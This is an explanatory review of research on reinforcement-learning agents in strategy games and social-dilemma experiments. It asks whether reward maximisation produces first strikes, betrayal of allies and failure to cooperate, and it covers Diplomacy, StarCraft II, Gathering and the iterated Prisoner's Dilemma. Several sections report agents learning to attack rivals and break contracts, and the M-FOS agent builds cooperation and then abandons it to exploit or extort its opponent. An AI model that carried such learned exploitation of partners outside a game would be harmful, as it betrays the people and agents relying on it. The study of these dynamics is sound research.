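# Aggression and betrayal learned by reinforcement-learning agents in strategy games

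## What are these agents trained to do, and what counts as aggression or betrayal?

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. A program (the "agent") acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers have used it to train agents for strategy games, including the board game Diplomacy, the video game StarCraft II and simulators of military combat. In all of these, players take ground and destroy armies, and in Diplomacy they also make alliances they may later break. How trained agents play is therefore evidence in the dispute over whether an agent that maximises reward will tend to attack first, turn on its allies and wipe out its opponents.

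### Learning from the result of a game

The *Introduction* to Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning explains the method with tic-tac-toe. The learner plays X against an opponent who sometimes makes mistakes. It receives an outcome-only reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss or draw, and earns nothing during the game.

The learner keeps a table, called its value function, of its current estimates of the probability of winning from every possible position. Positions with three Xs in a row start at 1, lost positions and full boards at 0, and everything else at 0.5. The learner usually chooses the legal move that leads to the position with the highest estimate. Occasionally it picks another move at random, because otherwise it would never find out about positions that it wrongly rates low. This rule for choosing moves is called its policy.

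After each move that it chose for its high number, the learner corrects the table:

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,[V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)]$$

Here $S_t$ is the position before the move, $S_{t+1}$ is the position after it, and $\alpha$ is a small positive fraction. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a position rated 0.5 that leads to a win rises to 0.55. In later games the position before that one also rises a little, so credit for the win spreads back to much earlier moves.

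Only the last move of a won game earns a reward, but the learner comes to value certain early moves because wins tend to follow them. Sutton and Barto note that it would learn to set multi-move traps for a shortsighted opponent, even though traps earn no reward themselves and the learner has no model of the opponent. An agent could learn to seize a neighbour's province in the same way.

Bigger games have too many positions for a table, so a neural network estimates the values and the move probabilities instead. The agent also needs opponents, and it usually gets them through self-play, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes as interaction with copies or past versions of oneself. For example, OpenAI's agent for the video game Dota 2 played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, according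 to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The older opponents were meant to prevent "strategy collapse", in which an agent learns the few tricks that beat its immediate predecessor and forgets how to play against other opponents.

Learning only from the final outcome is slow in long games, because the agent gets a single reward for thousands of decisions. Designers therefore often add rewards for events along the way, such as destroying units or taking ground, a practice called reward shaping. An agent rewarded for destroying units is likely to learn to destroy them.

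### The rules of Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players each run one of the Great Powers of Europe in the years before the First World War. Thirty-four provinces are supply centres. Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), each power starts with three, except Russia, which starts with four, and the other 12 start unoccupied. A player who controls 18 centres wins. The survivors can also agree to share a draw, and some groups stop after a fixed number of turns and give victory to whoever holds the most centres.

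A power has as many armies and fleets as it has centres, so when it captures a rival's centre, it gains a unit and the rival loses one. Some conflict is also unavoidable. A power that took all twelve unoccupied centres would hold only 15 (16 for Russia), so to reach 18 it must also take at least three centres (two for Russia) that other powers held at the start.

Each turn, all players secretly write orders for all their units, then reveal them simultaneously. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, and fleets can carry armies across water. All units are equally strong and a province has room for only one, so support decides most fights. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. France orders its unit in Paris into Burgundy. If Germany sends its unit in Munich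 there too, neither gets in. If France's unit in Marseilles supports the move, France has two against one and takes the province. But Italy can cut that support by moving from Piedmont into Marseilles, and then neither side gets in, so Germany needs Italy's help to keep France out. A player can also support a rival's unit. Under Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), this needs no consent and the rival cannot refuse it.

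Before writing orders, the players talk in public or in private. They may say anything, and their agreements, spoken or written, are not binding. Renegade Game Studios' *Diplomacy Quick Start Rules* (2023) state that lying and elimination are part of the game. The rules also warn that constant liars end up without allies, a serious handicap when no player starts out able to eliminate another alone. Researchers call the game with negotiation "press" Diplomacy and the version without communication "no-press".

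### StarCraft II and Atlatl

Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) opened the video game *StarCraft II* to reinforcement-learning research. In the game's most popular form, two players gather resources, construct buildings that produce units, raise an army and try to destroy all the opponent's buildings. Games run in real time and last from a few minutes to an hour. Players typically see only the parts of the map where they have units, so they have to send scouts to learn what the opponent is preparing.

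Atlatl, a combat simulator from the Naval Postgraduate School in California, is much simpler. A red and a blue force take turns on a grid of hexagons. *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning* (2025) describes the combat as deterministic, meaning that the same attack always has the same result. In the version used in *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (Black and Darken, 2025), blue's score is the points it earns by holding cities and damaging red units, minus the points red earns by holding cities and damaging blue units. Each unit starts with 100 strength points. A unit that falls below 50 leaves the board, and the other side collects its remaining points.

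### Why a third player changes things

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain always equals the others' total loss. Atlatl is a zero-sum game between two sides, and so is one-against-one StarCraft II when only the result counts. The two sides in such a game have no shared interests, so an agent has no ally to betray.

Two players can have reason to cooperate if their payoffs are not zero-sum. In Zhang and colleagues' account of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners who both lie to the police serve 2 years each, and two who both confess serve 7 each. If only one confesses, that one serves 1 year and the other serves 8. The prisoners do better if both lie than if both confess, but each can get an even shorter sentence by betraying the other.

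With three or more players, this kind of situation appears even when the total prize is fixed. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that seven Diplomacy players each have an equal chance of winning, about 14%. Two neighbours stop fighting each other, which raises their chances to 20% each and lowers the other five players' chances to 12% each. The total is still 100%, so the game among all seven remains zero-sum, but both neighbours have gained. Diplomacy's designer, Allan Calhamer, makes a similar point in *Introduction to Diplomacy* when he writes that if two powers attack one, the good player makes sure to be one of the two. Only one player can win outright, though, so an alliance between two players who both want to do so must eventually end.

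Seven-player games are also harder mathematically. Anthony and colleagues point out that a solution to a two-player zero-sum game comes with a worst-case guarantee, so an agent can work out a good strategy in advance and use it against anybody. There is no comparable guarantee with seven players. How well a strategy does depends on the other six, and an agent's treatment of its neighbours will partly reflect the neighbours it met in training. An agent that learns to attack early among copies of itself that also attack early has not necessarily learned good play in general.

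StarCraft II and Atlatl can therefore provide evidence about who attacks first and how much they destroy, but evidence about betrayal has to come from Diplomacy or other games with more than two sides.

### What to call an attack, and what to call a betrayal

Diplomacy's rulebook uses "attacking" for an order to move into an occupied province, which excludes moving into a rival's undefended supply centre. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) uses a broader definition, under which a player violates the peace with another by trying to enter a province where the other has a unit, by entering or holding a supply centre that the other owns, or by helping another unit do any of these things.

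An *instrumental attack* earns no immediate reward but raises the reward that the attacker can collect later. When agents are rewarded only for the outcome of the game, every useful attack is instrumental except the one that wins. In Atlatl, every point of damage counts towards the score, so an agent may attack only for the immediate reward.

A *first strike* is an attack on a player who has not yet attacked. First strikes are usually clear from the game record. Orders in Diplomacy are simultaneous, so two players can attack each other in the same turn, in which case both attacks are first strikes.

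Calling a first strike *preemptive* means claiming that the attacker struck because it expected an attack. Game records seldom show whether this is true. If an agent playing Germany moves from Burgundy into Paris while France has so far left Germany alone, the record looks the same whether the agent's network rated a French attack as likely, rated Paris as worth having whatever France did, or reproduced a move that human players often make. The agents built by Anthony and colleagues provide better evidence because they choose a move by sampling orders that the other players might give and averaging the estimated values of the resulting positions. A researcher could check whether those samples included a French attack, and whether the move into Paris still scored best without it. Another test is to change the position so that France can no longer attack but Paris is just as valuable, and see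 whether the agent still moves there.

*Betrayal* means attacking or abandoning a player with whom the agent has an agreement or an established pattern of cooperation. A *broken commitment* is any action that differs from what the agent said or agreed it would do, whatever its intention. Kramár and colleagues define broken commitments formally. Let $A_i$ be the set of actions open to player $i$. A contract between players $i$ and $j$ is a pair $(R_i, R_j)$, where $R_i \subseteq A_i$ contains the actions that $i$ may still take. Player $i$ breaks the contract by taking an action in $A_i$ that is outside $R_i$. A program can check for this every turn without information about motives, so broken commitments are much easier to count than betrayals.

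Aggression and betrayal can occur separately. In an example from the 2023 rulebook, Russia tells Germany that the Russian army in Prussia will leave, but then orders it to hold, so the German army coming from Berlin cannot get in. Russia has broken its word without attacking anyone. In no-press Diplomacy, an attack can be a betrayal even though no promise was made, as when two neighbours have supported each other's units for ten turns and one then marches into the other's home centres.

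*Complete elimination* means leaving an opponent with no supply centres in Diplomacy, no buildings in StarCraft II, or no units in Atlatl. This is how a player wins in StarCraft II, but a Diplomacy player can win with several rivals still on the map.

### Where an aggressive act can come from

An agent's attack may come from the rules of the game, code the designers wrote, imitation of human games, or learning driven by reward. Only the last of these bears directly on whether maximising reward produces aggression. Telling them apart requires a comparison that changes one factor and keeps the rest fixed.

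| Source of the act | Example | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | A StarCraft II player must destroy all enemy buildings to win | Train the same kind of agent under a different victory condition |
| Designers' code | Black and Darken's scripted units attack whenever an enemy is in range | Replace or switch off the scripted part |
| Imitation | Anthony and colleagues' agents start from a network that copies human moves | Set the trained agent beside that starting network, or beside an agent that never saw human games |
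| Learning from reward | An agent attacks more often as training goes on | Set the agent before training beside the agent after it, with the same rules, code and starting network |

Real systems tend to mix learned and hand-written parts. Black and Darken's main agent has a learned "manager" that only picks an area of the map for its units to head for, while a script controls the units and does all the shooting. Counting that agent's attacks would reveal little about what reward had taught it. The networks in Kramár and colleagues' Diplomacy agents first imitated human games and then improved through reinforcement learning, after which the researchers froze them and added hand-written procedures for negotiating. One type of agent does break contracts, but it does so because its designers gave it a procedure that ignores them when choosing a move.

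Imitation is probably the hardest source of aggression or betrayal to rule out, because an agent can play like a human without having copied one. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, quote David Silver of DeepMind on AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go through self-play. Over 40 days of training, it arrived at the corner patterns that human players had refined over centuries, and later replaced some of them with its own.

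The opposite mistake is also possible, because human habits can survive a good deal of reinforcement learning. A single turn allows at least $10^{21}$ combinations of legal orders, and Anthony and colleagues' agents compare only a small sample of them. In some versions, all or half of that sample comes from the original network that imitates people. Those agents would seldom consider a peaceful move that human players rarely make, even if it would have scored well.

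## Why do learning agents attack rivals or refuse to ally when neither is rewarded directly?

It is hard to tell which behaviour an agent learned from reward in Diplomacy or StarCraft II, because agents often start by copying people and the rules push every player towards conquest. Researchers have also built much smaller games in which unscripted agents start from random behaviour and the experimenter can change one condition at a time. In some of these games, agents often learn to attack each other even though an attack earns nothing and they can score without attacking. In others, two agents would do better as allies but often fail to form an alliance.

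### Tagging a rival to get its apples

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) puts two agents in *Gathering*, a grid world with a patch of apples. An agent earns 1 for each apple it collects, and the apple grows back after a set number of steps. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and a player hit twice is "tagged" and leaves the game for a set time. Neither player receives a reward or penalty for a tag, so Leibo and colleagues note that the only possible motive for tagging is competition over the apples.

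Each agent had its own neural network, which learned to estimate how much reward would follow from each of eight actions (moving, turning, firing or standing still). The two learned separately, and each treated the other as part of the environment, without modeling how the other learned. After 40 million training steps, the researchers measured aggression as the rate at which agents fired while both were in play.

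The experiments varied how fast apples grew back and how long a tagged player stayed out. Agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or the time-out was long, and less so when apples were plentiful or the time-out was short. These differences appeared early in training. When further training changed how often agents fired, it almost always made them fire more.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an apple appears once every 5 steps and two agents share the apples equally, so each collects 0.1 per step. If one agent removes the other for 25 steps, it gets all five apples that appear instead of 2.5, a gain of 2.5. Spending ten steps chasing and aiming loses it about 1 apple, which leaves a net gain of about 1.5. If apples instead grow back faster than either agent can pick them up, each agent is already collecting at full speed, so removing the other gains almost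 nothing and aiming still takes time.

The same example explains why, as Leibo and colleagues found, agents that discounted the future less attacked more. Discounting means that a reward counts for a little less with each step of delay. An attacking agent gives up apples while it aims and gains extra apples later, when it is alone. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99 (the experiment's default), the agent loses 0.96 apples in present value during ten steps of aiming and gains 2.01 from its time alone. If the factor is 0.9, it loses 0.65 and gains only 0.32, so attacking leaves it worse off.

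Agents can learn to attack out of fear of being exploited as well as out of greed. The researchers took peaceful policies from settings with plentiful apples and aggressive ones from settings with scarce apples, then compared their scores when played against each other. Most of the conflicts of interest they found were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Two aggressive agents tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets none. An agent may therefore do better by tagging even if it would prefer that nobody tagged. The firing rate alone does not show whether a given shot came from fear or greed.

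Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in *Gathering* but more cooperative in *Wolfpack*, the second game in the same study. In *Wolfpack*, two agents hunt a third player. When either touches the prey, every wolf within a certain radius earns a reward, which is larger if both are close. Wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger or the radius wider. Leibo and colleagues attribute the opposite effects of network size to extra capacity helping with whichever policy is harder to learn. Hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and coordinating a hunt takes more skill than hunting alone. These networks were tiny (two layers of 32 units by default), so little can be inferred about modern systems from their sizes, but the explanation does not depend on scale.

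### Scarcity that the agents cause themselves

In Gathering, the experimenters decided how scarce the apples were. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), a larger group of agents creates the scarcity. The chance that an apple grows back on each step depends on how many other apples remain within two squares: 10% if there are more than four, 5% for three or four, 1% for one or two, and zero for none. A patch that the agents strip completely stays bare until the game resets, after about 1,000 steps. A single hit from the beam removes a player for 25 steps, and again neither side gains or loses points directly.

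Training went through three phases.

- *Naivety* lasted for about the first 900 games. Agents wandered about and picked up apples they came across. Tagging brought no benefit while apples were everywhere, and the agents quickly learned not to do it.
- *Tragedy* followed. The agents had become good at harvesting, and they stripped the map in the first half of each game. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random.
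- *Maturity* began after about 1,500 games. Agents discovered that when very few apples were left, tagging a rival stopped it from taking them. They then learned to tag in conditions of greater and greater abundance. Meanwhile the total harvest recovered and slightly passed its original level.

The harvest recovered because agents in time-out cannot pick apples. Constant tagging kept the number of harvesters low enough for the apples to grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, agents frequently used up the apples before the game ended. Each agent learned aggression for its own benefit, but the group harvested more than it would have without the beam.

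The agents also tagged more than was best for the group. After 3,000 games, an agent with a tagging policy earned a higher return than one without, no matter how many others tagged, so each agent had an incentive to tag. But the average return was highest when seven agents did not tag.

These agents first learned not to attack and began attacking only when conditions changed, so maximising reward did not lead to aggression in all circumstances. But the aggression also spread beyond the emergencies in which it began, probably because apples left unpicked produce more apples. Keeping a rival away protects future harvests, which can make an attack worthwhile even when food is plentiful.

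A follow-up experiment in which only one of twelve agents had the beam supports this reading. That agent learned to hold a territory, drive others out of it and harvest sustainably inside, while the other eleven generally stripped the rest of the map. It collected more apples than the others while moving over a smaller area. When all the agents had beams, walls with a single entrance made territories easier to defend, and incomes became more unequal.

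### Why separate learners fail to form alliances

Two players in a zero-sum game can both gain by cooperating at the expense of a third, as in the invented Diplomacy example of two neighbours who stop fighting. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) tested whether agents would learn to cooperate this way by themselves.

Take two players in such a game and hold everyone else's policy fixed. The two now face a smaller game of their own, in which each can cooperate or defect. Let $R$ be what each gets if both cooperate and $P$ what each gets if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $T$ and the cooperator gets $S$. The pair faces an *alliance dilemma* if

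$$R > P, \qquad R > S, \qquad \text{and either } T > R \text{ or } P > S.$$

The first two conditions make the alliance worth having. The last gives a player a reason to stay out of it, through greed if $T > R$ (exploiting a partner is more rewarding than helping one) or fear if $P > S$ (defecting together is better than cooperating alone). Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random three-player games with two possible moves per player and found that 54% contained an alliance dilemma for some fixed policy of the third player.

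The game *Matching* shows how fear can prevent an alliance. Three players each choose A or B. If all three agree, each gets 1/3. If one differs from the other two, that player gets nothing and the others get 1/2 each. Suppose the third player always chooses A. The other two should then both choose B, which leaves the third with nothing. But each of them takes a risk by choosing B. If its partner chooses B, an agent gets 1/2 whether it chooses A or B. If its partner chooses A, it gets 1/3 for A and nothing for B. A is therefore never worse and sometimes better. The researchers trained both agents by gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts an agent's policy in the direction that raises its own expected reward. Unless the pair started out allied, both ended up choosing A.

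In *Odd One Out*, the player who differs from the other two takes the whole prize, and greed keeps agents from allying. Against a stubborn player who always chooses A, the other two, using the same strategy, do best if each chooses A three-quarters of the time, which earns each an average of 3/8 of the prize. In the learning runs, both drifted towards always choosing B, which wins outright if the partner chooses A. When both choose B, the stubborn player wins everything.

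In *Gifting*, which is closer to a real negotiation, three players each start with five chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player must give one of its own chips to another player or throw it away. Whoever holds the most chips at the end wins, and tied players share the prize. Two players who swap gifts would finish in a two-way tie worth 1/2 each, but three separately trained agents learned to throw away all their chips, which leaves a three-way tie worth 1/3 each. A gift helps the recipient at the giver's expense unless the recipient gives a chip back, and untrained agents do not do this reliably.

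When Hughes and colleagues replaced one learning agent with a program that copied how another agent treated it, that agent did learn to give, and the two shared the prize. The agents could learn to cooperate with a partner that already reciprocated, but they could not establish reciprocity among themselves. This is a failure to ally rather than a betrayal, because the learning agents had never cooperated with each other.

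The researchers then added contracts. On every turn, each agent could name a partner, an action for that partner and an action of its own. If two agents proposed the same contract, the game forced both to carry it out. Two agents with this ability learned to trade gifts and shut out a third agent that lacked it. When all three had it, they competed to be in the pair that made a contract.

A second version replaced force with punishment. An agent had six steps to do what it had promised, or it lost 1 point, as much as the whole prize was worth. This was harder to learn. Untrained agents act at random and so break their contracts, which teaches them that signing anything leads to a penalty, and they stop signing before they have learned to keep their word. To get past this, the researchers made pairs of agents propose a randomly chosen contract with at least 50% probability during training.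 Agents first signed deals in which both sides threw chips away, and later moved to deals in which both gave. They gave less often than under binding contracts, probably because agents still sometimes broke their promises. Reward taught these agents to use contracts, but the designers supplied the contracts, the penalty and the push to sign. (Kramár and colleagues later gave Diplomacy agents contracts and sanctions of their own.)

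### Learning with an eye to the other player's learning

In all the experiments so far, each agent learned as though the others' behaviour were fixed. Research on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma indicates that this assumption strongly affects what agents learn.

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses a version of the iterated prisoner's dilemma in which both players score −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 0 and the other scores −3. Each agent remembers only the previous round, so its whole policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

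Two ordinary learners almost always end up defecting. Defecting raises a player's score for the round by exactly 1 whatever the other does (0 instead of −1 if the other cooperates, −2 instead of −3 if it defects). Cooperating can raise a player's total score only if it makes the other player more cooperative later, and a randomly initialised opponent does not consistently reciprocate. Each agent's updates therefore push it towards defection, and cooperating becomes even less useful as its opponent defects more. Both finish near −2 per round, although mutual cooperation would have given each −1.

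Foerster and colleagues changed what the agent optimises. Write $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ for the two agents' policies and $V^1$ for the first agent's expected total reward. An ordinary learner adjusts $\theta^1$ to raise $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$. An agent using their method, called LOLA, adjusts it to raise

$$V^1(\theta^1,\ \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2),$$

where $\Delta\theta^2$ is the change the opponent is about to make in its next learning step. That change depends on $\theta^1$, because what the opponent learns depends on how the first agent treats it. If the first agent answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, the opponent's next update moves towards cooperation, and the first agent profits.

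Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents learned policies consistent with tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move) 81% of the time and averaged −1.06 per round. Pairs of ordinary learners did so 20.8% of the time and averaged −1.98. In both conditions the rules were identical and each agent maximised only its own score, with no added reward for cooperation, so the difference between mutual defection and tit-for-tat came from the learning method alone.

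The result also held, though less clearly, in the Coin Game, a grid game in which an agent earns 1 point for any coin it takes, but the other agent loses 2 points if the coin was its colour. Ordinary learners took every coin they could reach. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, or about 60% when they had to infer the opponent's policy from its behaviour.

Influence over an opponent's learning can serve exploitation equally well. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, trained an agent called M-FOS in a game about learning. Each "move" is the choice of a policy for one whole repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, after which the opponent updates its own policy, and M-FOS maximises its total score over 100 such moves. LOLA looks one learning step ahead, whereas M-FOS can plan across the opponent's entire development. Lu and colleagues report these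 average scores per round:

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner and ordinary learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and ordinary learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS and ordinary learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Against ordinary learners, M-FOS scored higher than it would have under mutual cooperation, while its opponent scored lower than it would have under mutual defection. In a run that Lu and colleagues plotted, M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the opponent had learned to cooperate, then alternated between a policy that took most of the gains and outright defection. The opponent learned too slowly to keep up. This counts as betrayal by the definition used here, because M-FOS established cooperation and then abandoned it for a higher score. Its designers had not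 programmed this strategy, and it had no human games to copy.

Against an opponent that always worked out its best response, M-FOS learned a strategy close to *zero-determinant extortion*, which William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. The extorter ties the two scores together so that any gain for the opponent brings the extorter a larger one. The opponent's best reply is to cooperate and accept the smaller share. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers had not expected a general-purpose learning method to find such a strategy.

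M-FOS's success against LOLA was less robust than the table suggests. The researchers trained M-FOS with two optimisation methods and reported the better result. A genetic algorithm found the exploitative strategy. With the same reward and opponent, a standard reinforcement-learning method called PPO led to scores of −1.03 and −1.02, almost exactly mutual cooperation.

M-FOS agents also cooperated with each other, though the training procedure mattered here too. At first they faced only ordinary learners, then they gradually faced other M-FOS agents more often. Lu and colleagues introduced this schedule because learning between two M-FOS agents is otherwise unstable and depends heavily on its initial conditions.

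LOLA is peaceful only in some games. Lu and colleagues also tested it in Chicken, where two players drive at each other. If both swerve, both get 0. If one goes straight, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both go straight, each loses 100. LOLA agents learned to go straight early on, which pressures an opponent into learning to swerve. This earned 0.94 against ordinary learners, close to the maximum of 1. Two LOLA agents, each trying to intimidate the other, averaged −85.96. *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA agents as "arrogant" because each assumes that its opponent is an ordinary learner, whose learning it can shape without having to adapt to any shaping in return, and this is false when the opponent is another LOLA agent.

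### What makes agents less aggressive or more cooperative

The most direct remedy is to change the reward. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, built fast versions of nine games of this kind and trained agents that exchange part of their rewards. With $n$ players, agent $i$ keeps a share $s$ of its own reward $r_i$ and receives an equal part of what each of the others gives away:

$$U_i = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

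The table gives average returns for five of the games. The column headings show how much another player's point is worth to an agent compared with its own, from 0 (fully selfish) to 1 (everyone shares a common reward).

| Game | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Harvest, open map | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest, two closed rooms | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
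| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

Harvest is based on Perolat and colleagues' apple game. In Clean Up, apples grow only if some agents leave them to clean a river, and in Gift Refinement, tokens become more valuable when an agent gives them away. Purely selfish agents did worst in all nine games, but how much concern for others was needed varied widely. On the open Harvest map, valuing another agent's point at a quarter of one's own had almost no effect. In Clean Up, the same weight raised the group's score from zero to 1,260, and a fully shared reward did worse than an equal mix of individual and shared reward. Guo and colleagues suggest that when everyone receives the same reward, an agent has trouble learning which of its actions helped and can also let others do the work.

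These results are about cooperation in general. In Harvest, the researchers measured returns and the number of apples left, but did not report how often agents fired at each other. Selfish agents left fewer than two apples on the map on average, while agents with a common reward left 18 to 24. The common reward thus removed the scarcity that set off the tagging in Perolat and colleagues' experiment, so it is reasonable to guess that it also reduced attacks.

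A preference for equal outcomes does not necessarily raise agents' returns. Guo and colleagues also trained agents with a penalty for straying from a target balance between their own reward and the average of the others'. On the open Harvest map, agents with equality as the target had a return of 68, slightly less than the 80 of agents whose target favoured only themselves. Agents whose target strongly favoured the others had returns of 238 to 255. Agents can satisfy a preference for equality even if they strip an orchard together and end up with equal shares of very little.

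Earlier work had more success by separating two kinds of inequality. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) compares agents penalized for earning more than others with agents penalized for earning less. The first kind cooperate without punishing anybody, but a group needs enough of them for this to work. In groups of five such agents, two took on most of the cleaning in a game like Clean Up. Even a few of the second kind can bring about cooperation, because they punish defectors by attacking them at around the time of the offence. These agents would rate as aggressive by a count of attacks, although they attack players who exploit the others.

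Researchers can also keep the reward entirely selfish and change whom the agents meet. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019), a population of agents played rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one condition, the agents were paired at random, and they quickly learned to defect and never stopped. In the other, each agent saw what every other agent had done in its last round and chose a partner, who could not refuse.

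The agents first learned to defect, then learned to pick out cooperators in order to exploit them. Cooperators were therefore chosen more often, which gave them more chances to earn. From about 5,000 games, agents learned to retaliate against exploiters. After about 15,000, most encounters ended in mutual cooperation, and tit-for-tat was the most common strategy. Since others could see only an agent's last move, an agent that had just punished a defector looked like a defector and was less likely to be chosen next time. Agents that always cooperated often earned the most, protected by others that punished defectors and lost chances to earn as a result.

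Agents that tried random moves too rarely failed to reach cooperation even in twice as many games, while those that tried them too often got there sooner but cooperated less. Diplomacy offers only part of this remedy, because players can choose whom to support but not who their neighbours on the map are.

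## How do agents trained to win treat their neighbours in Diplomacy without talking?

Players in no-press Diplomacy can still cooperate by supporting each other's units, and offering support can signal friendliness even when it doesn't affect the fighting. Researchers have trained agents for this version in several ways, from pure imitation of people to pure self-play, so we can compare how they treat their neighbours. One research group counted acts of cooperation, but most evidence about aggression comes from scores and expert players' comments.

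### Cooperation before and after reinforcement learning

Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained a neural network called DipNet on more than 150,000 games between people. DipNet learned to predict the orders a human would give in each position, and it played by following those predictions. The researchers then trained a second version further with reinforcement learning, with one network playing all seven powers against itself. Its reward was the average of two parts. One part gave 34 points for a win, or a share of the 34 in a draw. The other part, a form of reward shaping, gave +1 for each supply centre gained and −1 for each one lost, so the agent earned points directly for taking a neighbour's centre.

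To study cooperation, the researchers had each version play 1,000 games against copies of itself. They counted how many support orders went to another player's unit, and how many of those were effective, meaning that the attack or defence would have failed without the help. The last column below is the product of the two figures.

| Players | Support orders that went to another player's unit | Share of those that were effective | Effective help per 1,000 support orders |
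|---|---|---|---|
| People, with private negotiation | 14.4% | 23.6% | 34.0 |
| People, no-press | 14.7% | 7.7% | 11.3 |
| DipNet, imitation only | 7.4% | 10.2% | 7.5 |
| DipNet after reinforcement learning | 9.1% | 5.3% | 4.8 |

After reinforcement learning, DipNet offered help more often, but a smaller share of it made a difference, so effective help fell by about a third overall. Paquette and colleagues compare this with the ordinary learners in Foerster and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, which ended up defecting.

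Support can fail without defection, though, because a support order works only if it names the exact move that the other player makes. The agents may have become worse at coordinating without becoming more hostile, and the researchers did not count attacks. Part of the reward also came from taking centres, so the drop in cooperation may not be a result of training to win as such.

### Agents that plan one turn at a time

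Anthony and colleagues' agents also started by imitating people, but their reward depended only on the outcome: 1 for a win, an equal share for each survivor if the game ran out of time, and 0 otherwise. In each round of training, the agents used their sampling method to pick orders one turn at a time, and the network learned to make the same choices without it.

An agent trained with the strongest of Anthony and colleagues' methods scored 19.4% playing alone against six copies of DipNet, compared with the 14.3% each player would get if all seven shared the score equally. A lone DipNet scored 0.8% against six of the new agents. The researchers reported no measure of cooperation in these games, so the improvement could have come from better tactics, better-chosen allies or more betrayal.

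*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes SearchBot, a strong agent built without reinforcement learning. SearchBot has a network that learned from human games to predict players' orders and the final score. On each turn, SearchBot lists the most likely orders for all seven players and adjusts their choices over hundreds or thousands of rounds, until no player could gain much by changing only its own orders. It then plays its own part of this approximate equilibrium. The calculation covers one turn, and SearchBot assumes that everyone will play like the people in its training data after that.

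In 116 anonymous games against people on a popular Diplomacy website, SearchBot scored 26.6% and ranked 17th out of 901 players. Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion, reviewed seven of its games and found very different treatment of neighbours:

- As Russia, SearchBot seemed to signal an alliance to Turkey successfully, which impressed Goff.
- As England, it passed up several chances to attack Russia and won outright. Goff gave this game 10 out of 10.
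- As Austria, it "stabbed" (Diplomacy players' word for betraying an ally) as soon as it had a chance to win, which Goff considered appropriate.
- As Italy, it kept switching between attacking Austria and leaving it alone. Goff gave it 3 out of 10 and complained of a lack of patience.
- As France, it went on attacking Germany when it should have helped Italy stop another player from winning. Goff blamed greed and gave it 2 out of 10.

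Gray and colleagues noticed the French problem in other endgames too. When one power was about to win unless the others united, SearchBot sometimes kept attacking the players it needed as allies. They suggest several causes, none of which is a learned preference for attacking. In some positions, they confirmed that none of the orders SearchBot sampled could have prevented the loss. SearchBot also had relatively little human data on late positions. Its network receives only the board and the most recent orders, so it may predict poorly how players will behave after SearchBot attacks them.

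That last weakness could make an agent attack too much whatever its reward is. A neighbour that has been attacked often refuses to help or takes revenge several turns later. An agent that cannot predict this will overestimate how much it gains by attacking.

### An agent that never saw a human game

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, DORA, without any human games. It started from random networks and learned through self-play, with no reward shaping. On each turn of a training game, DORA computed an approximate equilibrium, much as SearchBot does. One network learned to propose the orders that appeared in these equilibria, and another learned to predict how well each player would finish. A new network would miss many good orders, so DORA also tried changing the orders of units in one small area of the map, and added the changed orders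 to its list of candidates if they did better.

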